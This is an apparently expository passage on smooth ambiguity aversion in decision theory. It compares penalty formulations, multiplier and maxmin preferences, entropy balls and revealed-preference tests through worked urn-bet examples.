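Raising both sides to the power 1/p and rearranging gives

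∫ XW dμ ≥ C(X) × (∫ W^r dμ)^(1/r)

Any weights for which the last factor is at least 1 therefore give a total of at least C(X). The weights W* = (C(X)/X)^(1−p) make the factor exactly 1 and give a total of exactly C(X). For negative p the same proof works with X and W exchanged. Hence

C(X) = min of ∫ XW dμ over all W ≥ 0 with (∫ W^r dμ)^(1/r) ≥ 1

This formula has no penalty term, and the set of permitted weights is the same for every action. It looks like maxmin expected utility, except that the weights Wμ need not sum to 1. For the urn bet with p = ½, W* = (0.75, 1.5), so the weights on the two models are 0.375 and 0.75, which add up to 1.125. The weighted sum is 4 × 0.375 + 1 × 0.75 = 2.25.

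The weights 0.375 and 0.75 are the rates at which the value of the bet rises with its expected utility under θ₁ and θ₂. They sum to more than 1 because the same gap between the models matters less to her at a higher level of utility. If expected utility rises by the same small amount under both models, the value rises by 1.125 times that amount.

Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into a prior. If the sum is m and the prior is Q, then W = mZ, and the smallest m that satisfies the constraint gives

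R(Q, s) = s × (E_μ[Z^(p/(p−1))])^((1−p)/p)

For p = ½ the factor is E_μ[1/Z]. At Q* = (1/3, 2/3) it equals ½ × 3/2 + ½ × 3/4 = 1.125, and multiplying by 2 gives 2.25. Because p appears inside the expectation over μ, information and attitude no longer enter as separate terms.

### The logarithm

As p approaches zero, the power mean approaches the geometric mean, whose ambiguity function is φ(x) = log x. Here the proof needs only the concavity of the logarithm. For any prior Q,

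log E_Q X = log ∫ ZX dμ ≥ ∫ log(ZX) dμ = log C(X) − KL(μ‖Q)

so C(X) is at most E_Q X × exp(KL(μ‖Q)). The two are equal when ZX is the same for every model, that is, when Q is proportional to μ/X. Therefore

R(Q, s) = s × exp(KL(μ‖Q))

For the urn bet, Q* = (0.2, 0.8), and expected utility under it is 1.6. The relative entropy is ½ log(0.5/0.2) + ½ log(0.5/0.8) = log 1.25. Multiplying 1.6 by the exponential of the relative entropy, 1.25, gives 2, the geometric mean of 4 and 1.

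The arguments of the relative entropy are reversed here. KL(Q‖μ) averages log(Q/μ) with the weights of Q, while KL(μ‖Q) averages log(μ/Q) with the weights of μ. The two are nearly equal when Q is close to μ. But as Q moves all its weight to θ₂, KL(Q‖μ) rises only to log 2, while KL(μ‖Q) grows without limit.

The budget problem explains why. When Q gives θ₁ no weight, utility under θ₁ doesn't count toward the budget, so it can be raised without limit. Because the logarithm has no upper bound, this makes the value of the whole profile arbitrarily large. The exponential φ never exceeds zero, so raising utility under θ₁ can only shrink that model's term in the average toward zero. Powers with p between 0 and 1 behave like the logarithm, and negative powers behave like the exponential.

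Drapeau and Kupper list the same three penalties with the signs reversed, and add a quadratic ambiguity function. In the notation used here, this is φ(x) = −(b − x)² for utilities up to some level b, and it is flat above b. The table uses b = 5. In its last row, ‖Z‖ is the square root of E_μ[Z²].

| Ambiguity function | Penalty function R(Q, s) | Q* for the urn bet | E_Q* X | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
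| −e^(−x) | s + KL(Q‖μ) | (0.05, 0.95) | 1.14 | 1.64 |
| −1/x (p = −1) | s / (E_μ[√Z])² | (0.06, 0.94) | 1.18 | 1.60 |
| log x | s × exp(KL(μ‖Q)) | (0.20, 0.80) | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| √x | s × E_μ[1/Z] | (0.33, 0.67) | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| −(5 − x)² | 5 − (5 − s)/‖Z‖ | (0.20, 0.80) | 1.60 | 2.08 |

The logarithm and the quadratic imply the same adjusted prior for this bet but different values, 2 and 2.08. So the adjusted prior alone does not determine an action's value.

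The penalties also depend differently on the level of utility. The excess of R over s is constant for the exponential, grows in proportion to s for the powers and the logarithm, and shrinks for the quadratic as s approaches 5. A smaller excess leaves the imaginary opponent freer, so a decision maker with a power function becomes less cautious as her prospects improve, while one with the quadratic becomes more cautious.

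### Why only the exponential gives a sum

A smooth rule belongs to the variational preferences if R(Q, s) has the form s + c(Q). Among concave ambiguity functions, only the linear and exponential φ meet this condition. For the linear φ, the penalty c(Q) is zero at Q = μ and infinite elsewhere.

The penalty R is a sum exactly when C(X + c) = C(X) + c for every profile X and constant c. If R is a sum, adding c to every utility raises E_Q X by c under every prior, so it raises the minimum by c. Conversely, suppose C has this property. The profiles within a budget of s + c are exactly those within a budget of s with c added to every entry. Adding c raises the value of each profile by c, so R(Q, s + c) = R(Q, s) + c, and R is a sum. Drapeau and Kupper prove this equivalence for risk measures in general, where the property is called cash additivity.

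(A variational rule might use some other formula to rank the same profiles. But if its lowest cost is zero, as is standard, then it gives a sure s the value s. Two rules that rank all profiles alike and agree on sure amounts must assign the same values, so this possibility adds nothing.)

The second step finds the functions φ for which adding c to every utility raises the value by exactly c. Suppose φ is twice differentiable and μ gives positive weight to at least two models. When the models disagree only slightly, the deduction for ambiguity is about variance / (2T(mean)), where T = −φ′/φ″ is the ambiguity tolerance. Adding c to every utility shifts the mean by c and leaves the variance unchanged, so the value can rise by exactly c only if T(mean + c) = T(mean). This must be true at every mean and for every c, so T is constant or infinite. If T is constant at 1/a, then φ″ = −aφ′, so φ′ is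 proportional to e^(−ax) and φ is exponential. If T is infinite, φ″ is zero and φ is linear.

Adding 10 units of utility to the urn bet tests this. The exponential rule with a = 1 values the new bet, (14, 11), at 11.645, exactly 10 more than the original. The square root rule values it at 12.455, compared with 2.25 for the original, so its deduction for ambiguity falls from 0.25 to 0.045.

Klibanoff and colleagues derived the exponential function in the same way. According to Hashidate, they required the decision maker's ranking to stay the same after a common shift in utility, without assuming that φ is differentiable.

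### Strzalecki's axioms

One can also start with variational preferences and look for the behaviour that singles out relative entropy among the possible costs. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini doubted that such behaviour existed and considered relative entropy a convenient functional form, like the Cobb–Douglas function in consumer theory. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki 2007), the working version of his 2011 article, proved that it exists, with axioms that Savage had already used for expected utility.

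Strzalecki's acts give the decision maker a lottery with known odds in each state of the world. Strzalecki proves that a variational preference is a multiplier preference if and only if it satisfies three of Savage's axioms. The first, the *sure-thing principle*, requires that if two acts agree outside some event, her choice between them does not depend on what they pay outside it. The second requires that her choice of which of two events to bet on does not depend on the size of the prizes. The third, a continuity condition, requires that if she strictly prefers one act to another, the states can be divided so finely that changing either act on any one piece does not change her preference.

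The sure-thing principle is on this list even though the choices in Ellsberg's examples famously violate it. Strzalecki explains that a multiplier decision maker follows expected utility when she chooses among lotteries with known odds, and also when she chooses among bets on the states. Her utility function is more concave for the bets than for the lotteries, so she departs from expected utility only when she compares a bet with a lottery.

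Without the lotteries, nobody could observe this difference. In Strzalecki's example, one person has utility −e^(−x) for money and trusts his probabilities completely. Another has utility x and a relative-entropy penalty with κ = 1. They make the same choices among all bets whose money prizes depend only on the state, but only the second would pay extra for a bet on an urn with a known mix. In the urn example, the draw from an urn with given contents supplies the known odds.

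Strzalecki concludes that multiplier preferences are exactly the overlap between variational preferences and *second-order expected utility*, the rule that averages φ of the expected utility in each state. If we treat the models as the states, the smooth rule is second-order expected utility, so his result agrees with the argument from shifts. His continuity axiom limits the theorem, though, because it requires states that can be divided into finer and finer pieces, and two possible contents of an urn cannot be. The argument from shifts works even when there are only two models.

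Replacing relative entropy by another distance therefore keeps the worst case but loses the average. For example, take the cost κE_μ[(Z − 1)²], known as the chi-squared divergence. Hashidate computes that, if no model's utility exceeds the mean by 2κ or more, the minimum is

mean − variance / (4κ)

With κ = 1 this gives 2.5 − 2.25/4 = 1.94 for the urn bet, attained at the prior (0.125, 0.875). No ambiguity function reproduces this variational rule, because only an exponential one could, and the exponential rule gives a different value.

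### Two doubts and one penalty

In Hashidate's main results, the decision maker doubts each of her models as well as her prior over them. For each model, she considers other distributions of outcomes, with a penalty of λ times their relative entropy from the model. This gives each model a pessimistic value, and she combines these values using the exponential rule with a = 1/κ. As λ goes to infinity, she trusts every model completely, and her rule becomes the exponential smooth rule.

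Hansen and Sargent used a pair of penalties like this in 2007 and pointed out that the two steps merge into one when λ = κ. The value is then

−κ log E[e^(−u/κ)]

where the expectation uses the predictive distribution. For the urn bet, let both prices be 4. The values under the two models are −4 log(½ + ½e^(−2)) = 2.26 and −4 log(⅞ + ⅛e^(−2)) = 0.46, and the exponential rule with a = ¼ combines them into 1.26. Applied directly to the predictive probability of 5/16, the formula gives −4 log(11/16 + (5/16)e^(−2)), which is also 1.26.

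So when the penalty parameters are equal, the disagreement between the models no longer matters. The decision maker would give the same value to a bet on an urn said to contain five black balls out of sixteen, if she also doubted that description with a penalty parameter of 4.

Conversely, Hashidate proves that if λ ≠ κ and the prior is not concentrated on one model, the combined cost is never a single relative entropy. Hashidate also proves that if λ is fixed and φ can be any continuous, increasing function for combining the models, the two steps merge only when φ is the exponential with a = 1/λ. This derivation requires the merger to work for every set of models and every prior, but assumes nothing about shifts in utility.

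When the prices differ, an observer who assumes a single price finds that it changes with the bet. For small stakes, the single price θ′ that fits a given bet satisfies

1/θ′ = (1 − D)/λ + D/κ

where D is the share of the payoff's predictive variance that comes from disagreement between the models. Hashidate's example has two forecasts for next year. Both give a normal year probability 0.3, but one gives a boom 0.5 and a crash 0.2, and the other reverses these. With λ = 1 and κ = 3, a claim that pays in a normal year requires θ′ = 1, because the forecasts agree about it. A claim that pays in a boom has D of about 0.10 and requires θ′ = 1.06. No single price fits both, but the two observations together reveal λ and κ.

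### Constant absolute and constant relative ambiguity aversion

An economist using the smooth rule has to choose φ, and assumptions about how ambiguity aversion changes as the decision maker gets better off can narrow the choice. *Constant absolute ambiguity aversion* means that adding the same amount to every expected utility leaves her ranking unchanged, which makes φ exponential. *Constant relative ambiguity aversion* means that multiplying every expected utility by the same positive number leaves her ranking unchanged. For positive utilities, this makes φ a power function or the logarithm.

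The effect of the exponential rule therefore depends on the scale of utility. If we quadruple the urn's prize to €256, its utility doubles and the profile becomes (8, 2). Under the square-root rule, the adjusted prior is still (1/3, 2/3), and the sure amount worth as much as the bet quadruples, from €5.06 to €20.25. Under the exponential rule with a = 1, the adjusted probability of θ₁ falls from 0.047 to 0.002, and the sure amount rises only from €2.70 to €7.24. By Strzalecki's uniqueness result, multiplying the utility function by a constant leaves the preferences unchanged only if κ is multiplied by the same constant.

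However, people gain and lose money, and utility is a construct of the theory. *Ambiguity Aversion and Wealth Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2019) instead defines the two attitudes by changes in wealth, so the appropriate φ depends on u. With u(c) = √c, multiplying all final wealth by k multiplies every utility by √k, so constant relative ambiguity aversion requires a power or logarithmic φ. With u(c) = log c, the same change adds log k to every utility, so constant relative ambiguity aversion requires an exponential φ. A macroeconomist who switches from square-root to logarithmic utility and wants to keep constant relative ambiguity aversion must therefore replace a multiplicative penalty with an additive one.

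If u(c) = −e^(−γc), adding w euros to wealth multiplies every utility by e^(−γw) instead of shifting it by a constant. Constant absolute ambiguity aversion with respect to wealth therefore requires φ(x) = −(−x)^q with q ≥ 1, defined on negative utilities. Bäuerle and Mahayni obtain this function when u and v are both exponential. Shifts in wealth and shifts in utility coincide only when u is linear, and the exponential φ then gives constant absolute ambiguity aversion with respect to both.

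Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also find that people can be classified by how their absolute ambiguity aversion changes with wealth only if their risk aversion does not change with wealth. In the one experiment they know of, by Baillon and Placido, about 60% of subjects met that condition. Among these, most of the risk-neutral subjects had constant absolute ambiguity aversion, as an exponential φ implies. Most of the risk-averse subjects became more ambiguity averse as they got richer. This is evidence against an exponential φ for them, because extra wealth pulls their utilities closer together, so an exponential φ would deduct less for ambiguity.

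### Extreme aversion

As the decision maker becomes more ambiguity averse, the adjusted prior for a fixed action moves to the model under which the action does worst. The reason is that −1/T is the derivative of log φ′. For two models with X(θ₁) > X(θ₂), integrating it between the two utilities gives

Q*(θ₁)/Q*(θ₂) = μ(θ₁)/μ(θ₂) × exp(−∫ dx/T(x))

where the integral runs from X(θ₂) to X(θ₁). If the tolerance falls toward zero over that range, the integral grows without limit and the better model loses all its weight. For the urn bet, the exponential function gives adjusted odds of e^(−3a), and the power function gives 4^(−(1−p)). These odds are one half for the square root, a quarter for the logarithm and about one in a million for p = −9.

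With the exponential function, expected utility and penalty change as follows.

| a | Q* | E_Q* X | KL(Q*‖μ)/a | C(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.426, 0.574) | 2.28 | 0.11 | 2.39 |
| 1 | (0.047, 0.953) | 1.14 | 0.50 | 1.64 |
| 10 | (0.000, 1.000) | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.07 |

The penalty is largest at intermediate values of a. At a = 0.1 the prior hardly moves, and at a = 10 it moves as far as it can, but the penalty per unit of movement is small.

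The worst-case formula also shows how quickly the value approaches Wald's worst case. A prior that puts all its weight on the worst model, θ₂, has relative entropy log(1/μ(θ₂)) with respect to μ, so C(X) lies between 1 and 1 + log(1/μ(θ₂))/a. With the even prior, the upper limit is 1 + 0.69/a. With a prior probability of 1/1000 on θ₂, it is 1 + 6.9/a, so a must be ten times as large to give the same limit. Models that tie for worst share the weight in their original proportions.

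Bäuerle and Mahayni find the same movement in their investment problem, where the adjusted probability of high growth falls to zero as ambiguity aversion rises. But the adjusted prior need not concentrate on one model if the decision maker can hedge. Suppose φ is exponential and she can mix the urn bet with an action whose profile is (0, 3). For every a above about 0.23 she chooses a mixture, and its profile approaches (2, 2) as a grows. At each of these mixtures the adjusted prior is (1/3, 2/3), the only prior under which the two actions have the same expected utility.

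## How does this differ from maxmin over a fixed set of priors?

Maxmin expected utility also values an action under its worst prior, but it takes that prior from a set K that is the same for every action, and it applies no penalty to any prior in the set. Except in two extreme cases, the smooth rule cannot be written this way, because no single set of priors gives C(X) for every action.

### Adding and multiplying

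Under any prior, adding c to every model's expected utility raises the average by c, and multiplying them all by a positive number k multiplies the average by k. Maxmin takes the lowest of these averages over a fixed set, so its value changes in the same way:

C(X + c) = C(X) + c and C(kX) = kC(X)

The table gives the value of the urn bet, of the bet plus one sure unit of utility, and of the bet doubled.

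| Rule | (4, 1) | (5, 2) | (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Smooth, φ = √x | 2.25 | 3.331 | 4.5 |
| Maxmin, each model at least 1/4 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| Smooth, φ = −e^(−x) | 1.645 | 2.645 | 2.691 |
| Wald's worst case | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With a fixed set, adding 1 to the bet adds 1 to its value and doubling the bet doubles its value, so the second number in a row is 1 more than the first and the third is twice the first. The exponential rule meets the first condition because its penalty is additive, but its third number is 2.691 where a fixed set requires 3.289. Doubling the bet widens the gap between the models from 3 to 6, and the exponential's adjusted prior depends on the size of that gap. The square root meets the doubling condition, but its second number is 3.331 where a fixed set requires 3.25.

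A penalised worst case that passes both tests must be maxmin. If it passes the addition test, then R(Q, s) = s + c(Q), where c(Q) is the penalty on the prior Q. If it passes the multiplication test, then R(Q, ks) = kR(Q, s), because the profiles within a budget of ks are those within a budget of s, each multiplied by k. Together these equations imply that c(Q) = kc(Q) for every positive k, so the penalty on each prior is either zero or infinite. K is the set of priors with zero penalty.

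A smooth rule passes the addition test only if its ambiguity tolerance T is constant, and it passes the multiplication test only if T doubles when utility doubles. T can meet both conditions only if it is infinite or zero. If T is infinite, φ is linear and K contains only μ. If T is zero, we have the limit of extreme ambiguity aversion, where K contains every prior over the models to which μ gives positive probability. So no ambiguity function corresponds to the moderate set in the table, which contains the priors that give each model at least 1/4.

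The two kinds of rule also differ when stakes are small. Suppose the decision maker has 2 units of utility for sure and can buy or sell claims that pay one unit if θ₁ is the true model. With the moderate set, her worst prior gives θ₁ probability 1/4 if she buys and 3/4 if she sells, so she does not trade at any price between 1/4 and 3/4. With the square root, the deduction for ambiguity shrinks with the square of the stake, so she buys at least a little at any price below 1/2 and sells at least a little at any price above it. Economists call the fixed-set preference *kinked* because its indifference curves have a corner where utility is the same under every model.

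### A fixed set of weights

The formula for power functions, a lowest weighted sum over a fixed set of weights, comes closest to maxmin. For the square root and the even prior, the set contains all pairs of positive weights (w₁, w₂) with

1/w₁ + 1/w₂ ≤ 4

and the minimum for the urn bet is at (0.375, 0.75).

Only one pair in the set, (1/2, 1/2), sums to 1, as probabilities must. Neither dropping the other pairs nor rescaling them to sum to 1 would give the bet's value of 2.25. Dropping them would return us to expected utility. Rescaling them would give every prior that puts some weight on both models, and the bet's value would fall to Wald's worst case of 1.

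The rule fails the addition test because its weights sum to more than 1. They sum to 1.125 for the urn bet. For (5, 2), the minimum moves to about (0.41, 0.65), and the weights sum to 1.05. As she becomes better off, the weights she uses get closer to her actual beliefs.

### Entropy balls

One version of robust control does use a fixed set. The imaginary opponent faces no penalty for relative entropy, but must choose a prior from an *entropy ball* of radius η, the set of priors whose relative entropy from μ is at most η. This is maxmin over a fixed set, so it passes both invariance tests and therefore cannot be the exponential smooth rule, although the two are often treated as interchangeable.

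For the urn bet with a = 1, the exponential rule's adjusted prior is (0.047, 0.953), and its relative entropy from μ is 0.502. This is also the worst prior in the ball of that radius around μ, since any prior in the ball with lower expected utility would also have a lower sum of expected utility and penalty. But the bet is worth 1.142 with the ball and 1.645 with the penalty. The difference of 0.502 is the penalty, which maxmin over the ball leaves out.

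If the bet doubles, the exponential rule moves to the prior (0.002, 0.998), whose relative entropy is 0.676, so the ball must grow to that radius to give the same prior. If the radius stays at 0.502, the ball's worst prior stays at (0.047, 0.953).

Lagrange multipliers connect the penalty and ball versions, because κ = 1/a is the penalty per unit of relative entropy. In the penalty version, κ is fixed and the distance the prior moves depends on the action. In the ball version, the distance is fixed and the multiplier depends on the action. At a radius of 0.502, the multiplier is 1 for the urn bet and 2 for the doubled bet.

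Hansen and Sargent, with Gauhar Turmuhambetova and Noah Williams, worked out this relationship in 2006, and their equivalence holds for a given decision problem. When the decision maker can mix the actions on a menu, the best action under the penalty version is also best under the ball version if the ball's radius is the relative entropy of that action's adjusted prior. By the supporting-line argument, no action on the menu has higher expected utility under the adjusted prior than the chosen one. The adjusted prior is in the ball, so any other action's worst case is no better than its expected utility under that prior. The chosen action's worst case in the ball is exactly its expected utility under the adjusted prior, so no other action has a better worst case.

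Take again the menu that mixes the urn bet with the profile (0, 3), where the exponential rule's adjusted prior is (1/3, 2/3), with relative entropy 0.057. With a = 1, she puts about 62% into the urn bet, which gives the profile (2.46, 1.77). Under a ball of radius 0.057, this mixture is still among the best, but so is every other mixture with at least half in the urn bet, since all of them are worth exactly 2. With a slightly smaller radius she would choose the urn bet alone, and with a slightly larger one she would choose the full hedge, (2, 2). (The tie arises because the menu is a straight line. It disappears if utility under each model is a strictly concave function of the amount invested.)

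The matching radius must be recomputed for each new menu. This matters to an economist who estimates caution in one problem and uses the estimate to predict behaviour in another. If she carries over κ, she predicts that doubling the stakes will make people more pessimistic about the models, whereas if she carries over η, she predicts that it will not.

### Betting on red and betting on black

The action also determines the prior in Ellsberg's case. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls, and the share of red is either 0.75 or 0.25, with an even prior. A winning bet pays one unit of utility. A bet on red has the profile (0.75, 0.25), and with the square root it is worth

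(½√0.75 + ½√0.25)² = 0.467

A bet on black has the profile (0.25, 0.75) and is also worth 0.467, while a bet on an urn known to be half red is worth 0.5. She prefers the known urn whichever colour she bets on.

Her adjusted prior is (0.366, 0.634) when she bets on red and (0.634, 0.366) when she bets on black. In each case her chance of winning under the adjusted prior is 0.433. By Ellsberg's argument, no single prior explains both choices.

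But a fixed set can explain both choices. If K contains all priors that give each model at least 0.433, then each bet is worth 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.433 = 0.467, the same as under the smooth rule. The worst prior is at one end of the set for the bet on red and at the other end for the bet on black. So Ellsberg's original choices are evidence against a single prior, but they don't distinguish maxmin from smooth ambiguity.

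The two rules give different values once she has something besides the bet. If we add one sure unit of utility to the bet on red, maxmin over the fixed set gives 1.467 and the smooth rule with the square root gives 1.490. With two models, the worst prior in a fixed set depends only on which model is better for the action, whereas the smooth rule's adjusted prior also depends on the action's utility under each model.

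### The dual theory

Bäuerle and Mahayni credit the link between the ambiguity function and distorted probabilities to a 2014 paper, Iwaki and Osaki's *The Dual Theory of the Smooth Ambiguity Model*. Iwaki and Osaki do distort the prior over models, but the preference they obtain differs from the smooth rule.

They build on the economist Menahem Yaari, who in 1987 reversed the roles of money and probability in expected utility. Expected utility applies a curve to payoffs and uses probabilities as they are, while Yaari's dual theory applies a curve to probabilities and uses payoffs as they are. Iwaki and Osaki do the same one level up. They drop the ambiguity function and apply an increasing function g, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, to the prior μ. (They write φ for this function, but it acts on probabilities and is not the φ of the smooth rule.) The value of an action is

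∫ g( μ(X > t) ) dt

where μ(X > t) is the prior probability that the true model gives the action an expected utility above t, and t runs from 0 to the highest utility. If there are two models and the better one has prior probability p, this becomes

(1 − g(p)) × lower utility + g(p) × higher utility

Their key axiom is a version of independence, the expected-utility axiom that mixing two options with the same third option does not change their ranking. In expected utility the mixture is a lottery over the options, but in the dual theory it is an average of their utilities rank by rank, which pairs the best result of one option with the best result of the other. This never lets one option hedge another, so an ambiguity-averse person has no reason to change her ranking.

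Iwaki and Osaki prove that the decision maker is ambiguity averse, in the sense of Klibanoff and colleagues, exactly when g is convex. For example, if g(p) = p² and the prior is even, the better model has weight 1/4, and the urn bet is worth ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 1 = 1.75. This is the same value as in the maxmin row of the table, and the two rules agree on every profile.

The agreement follows from a theorem Schmeidler published in 1989. If g is convex, the dual rule is maxmin over the set of priors Q for which Q(A) ≥ g(μ(A)) for every set A of models. When g(p) = p² and the prior is even over two models, these are the priors that give each model a probability of at least 1/4. So a convex distortion gives a fixed set of priors, which the smooth rule gives only at its extremes.

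The two theories therefore make different predictions. Under the dual theory, the weight on θ₂ is 3/4 for the urn bet, for the same bet plus 10 units of utility, and for a bet with a tenth of the gap. Under the smooth rule with the square root, it is 2/3 for the urn bet and about 0.53 once she has the extra 10 units. A proof that relies on the dual theory's distortion does not apply to the smooth rule, even though both rules give more weight to bad models.

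### What purchases can reveal

An experimenter sees prices and what people buy, but not their utility profiles. *Revealed-preference tests* check such data for inconsistencies without assuming a formula for utility. In a typical experiment, the subject divides a budget among securities that each pay out in one state of the world, such as one colour of ball.

Chambers, Echenique and Saito (2016), in *Testing theories of financial decision making*, show what the two invariance tests imply for data of this kind when utility is linear in money. Each list of prices, rescaled to sum to one, can be treated as a prior. The purchases are consistent with maxmin over a fixed set exactly when each bundle's expected payoff is no higher under its own price list than under any other price list in the data. This follows from the same tangent argument. A buyer chooses the point where her budget line touches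 an indifference curve, so the price list is the worst prior for the bundle she buys.

Two purchases can be enough to reject maxmin over a fixed set of priors. Suppose each model has one security and money is measured in units of utility. Someone with the exponential rule and a = 1 buys (4, 1) at prices (0.047, 0.953) and (8, 2) at prices (0.002, 0.998). The first bundle has an expected payoff of 1.14 under its own prices but 1.01 under the second prices, and maxmin over a fixed set does not allow this.

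The exponential buyer satisfies a weaker condition that Chambers and colleagues give for variational preferences. With two purchases and two securities, the condition says that the security for θ₁ must not cost more in the purchase where the buyer's holding of it exceeds her holding of the other security by more. A buyer with the square-root rule can violate this. She buys (4, 1) when the security for θ₁ costs 1/3 and (15, 11) when it costs 0.46, so the gap between her holdings rises from 3 to 4 even though the price is higher.

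The paper also shows that a variational preference can explain any purchases that a preference with the addition property can explain. Variational preferences are averse to uncertainty, so under these assumptions market data can unfortunately never show that someone lacks this aversion. This is because budgets are flat, and a buyer facing a flat budget never needs to choose a point where her indifference curve bows away from the origin.

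When utility may be concave, the tests are more complicated, and for two states the paper gives a condition for maxmin. Chambers and colleagues tested this condition on data from an experiment in which John Hey and Noemi Pace asked 129 people to divide 50 tokens between the colours of balls in a glass box. A fan kept the balls moving so that nobody could count them. Maxmin could explain the choices of 3% to 8% of the subjects, depending on the type of problem. Expected utility did no better, since it is a special case of maxmin.

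These tests are exact, so a subject can fail by making one mistake in a dozen choices. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019), a later laboratory and panel study, also found that most subjects' choices failed the exact tests, and then measured how large the violations were.

Testing the smooth rule itself is harder. Bayer, Bose and colleagues (2013), in *Ambiguity revealed*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for purchases to be consistent with smooth ambiguity or with variational preferences. The conditions for expected utility, maxmin and multiplier preferences are special cases. They apply the tests to a portfolio experiment, solving the systems of inequalities that make up the conditions by searching a grid of values. Chambers and colleagues object that this search cannot be conclusive because the answer depends on how fine the grid is.

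Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, explain why the smooth rule is hard to test. A choice under this rule depends on u, φ and μ together, and none of them is observed. Even if φ and μ were known, the conditions on u would not be linear, because φ acts on expected utilities. With a kinked rule, once the weights on the best and worst cases are fixed, the conditions on u are linear inequalities that a computer can check. Dembo and colleagues therefore test a kinked rule, not the smooth one. Demuynck and Staner (2024) also give a computationally efficient test for maxmin in *A Revealed Preference Test for Choquet and Max-Min Expected Utility*.

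The data come from *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2014). Each of 154 subjects divided a budget among three securities 50 times, at prices that changed each time. Subjects knew that state 2 had probability 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between states 1 and 3. Someone who dislikes ambiguity can buy equal amounts of the securities for states 1 and 3, which gives the same payoff in either state.

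The kinked rule in the test gives extra weight to whichever of the two uncertain states pays less. When the subject is ambiguity averse, this rule is maxmin over a fixed set of priors. Dembo and colleagues score each subject by the largest share to which all her budgets can be scaled down while her choices are consistent with a given rule. At a score of 0.9, she wastes up to 10% of her budget, judged by that rule.

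| Rule | Subjects who score above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 28.6% |
| Kinked rule | 39.6% |
| Any rule with one even prior | 44.8% |
| Better of the last two for each subject | 50.0% |
| Any rule that treats states 1 and 3 alike and respects known odds | 68.2% |

The last row is an upper limit for both the smooth rule and the kinked rule. For 18.2% of subjects, some other rule could pass the 0.9 mark although neither the kinked rule nor a single prior does. The smooth rule may account for some of these subjects, but these tests cannot show how many.

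One subject bought nearly equal amounts of the two uncertain securities in almost every round, as a kinked rule predicts over a range of prices. Another kept the two amounts close but not equal, as a smooth rule would imply. The second subject's score was 0.80 under expected utility and 0.87 under the kinked rule, against an upper limit of 0.95.

Ahn and colleagues estimated a smooth rule for each subject, assuming particular formulas for u and φ. Dembo and colleagues point out that the data then determine only the product of the ambiguity parameter and the scale of utility. The same problem arises with multiplier preferences.

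### Recovering u, φ and μ

In *Identification of smooth ambiguity*, Polemarchakis, Selden and Song (2025) study whether an investor's purchases determine the parts of the smooth rule, assuming she follows it. They suppose that her demand for each asset is known at every price and that the market has too few assets to insure against every risk.

The separation comes from the assets' payoffs. Suppose one asset has the same distribution of payoffs under every model, like a bet on an urn with a known mix. How the investor divides money between this asset and a riskless one depends only on her attitude to risk, so it reveals u. For some versions of the rule, the argument uses an asset whose mean and variance differ under only one of the models. The prior μ is then unique if the extra utility from buying a little more of each asset, viewed as a function of the portfolio, is linearly independent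 across models.

Without such conditions, two different smooth preferences can produce identical purchases. In one of their examples, φ is the logarithm for both investors, but one has a power function for u and the other has the same power function plus a wave in the logarithm of wealth. The states come in two pairs, and every portfolio pays e^π (about 23) times as much in one state of each pair as in the other. That factor shifts the wave by half a cycle, and the probabilities are such that the wave's effects on expected utility cancel out in every portfolio. The two investors therefore make the same purchases, even though their attitudes to risk differ.

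If ambiguity aversion changes as people become better off, it can also be confused with a change in the prior. Under the square-root rule, the deduction for ambiguity in the urn bet falls from 0.25 to 0.17 when we add one unit of utility under both models. An observer who saw only the smaller deduction could attribute it to lower ambiguity aversion or to a different prior.

Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, a paper from September 2026, allows both to happen. The prior and the ambiguity function may depend on v, the level of utility that the decision maker considers as good as the action. She likes an action at least as much as a sure v if

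∫ φ_v(X) dμ_v ≥ φ_v(v)

The standard smooth rule is the special case in which neither φ_v nor μ_v changes with v.

Ozbek then describes choices that would separate the two at a fixed v, using acts that may depend on the true model as well as the outcome. In the urn with one black ball out of eight, raising utility by 7 small units after a black ball and lowering it by 1 after any other ball leaves expected utility unchanged. The decision maker is therefore indifferent to both this change and its reverse, and the ratio of 7 to 1 reveals the odds she uses within that model. Under Ozbek's assumptions, shifting utility between models gives no such two-sided indifference, so the experimenter instead finds which gain under one model exactly makes up for a given loss under another. Many such comparisons reveal the weights on the models and the shape of φ_v near v, and repeating them at other levels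 of v shows whether the beliefs, the attitude or both have changed.

The procedure needs at least three models, because utility under the third has to offset the changes the experimenter makes under the other two. The urn with two possible contents would provide only two.

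## When does the decision maker act like a Bayesian with one adjusted prior?

The formula C(X) = min over Q of R(Q, E_Q X) gives the right value for every action, but the worst prior may differ from one action to the next. A decision maker who chooses from a menu solves

max over X of min over Q of R(Q, E_Q X)

where the imaginary opponent picks the prior after seeing her action. To act like a Bayesian, she needs one prior Q* under which her chosen action has the highest expected utility on the whole menu. An economist who wanted to find that prior without knowing the action would reverse the order:

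min over Q of max over X of R(Q, E_Q X)

R never falls when expected utility rises, so the inner problem is now to maximise expected utility under a given Q. The reversed problem's value is at least as high as the original's, because the decision maker can adapt her action to the prior. The minimax interchange is valid when the two values are equal, which isn't always the case.

### Three actions that no single prior can explain

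Suppose φ is the logarithm, the prior is even, and the menu has three actions with profiles A = (9, 1), B = (1, 9) and C = (4, 4).

| Action | Smooth value | Its adjusted prior | Best action under that prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (0.1, 0.9) | B, with 8.2 |
| B | 3 | (0.9, 0.1) | A, with 8.2 |
| C | 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | A or B, with 5 |

She picks C. The worst-case formula gives the correct value in every row. For example, A's expected utility under (0.1, 0.9) is 1.8, and the penalty multiplies it by 5/3 to give 3.

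Yet no Bayesian would pick C. Under a prior (q, 1 − q), A has expected utility 1 + 8q and B has 9 − 8q. These average 5, so at least one is 5 or more, while C has 4 under every prior. If the opponent chooses the prior first, the even prior is the opponent's best choice, because it carries no penalty and limits the decision maker to an expected utility of 5. The value is therefore 5 in this order and 4 when she chooses the action first.

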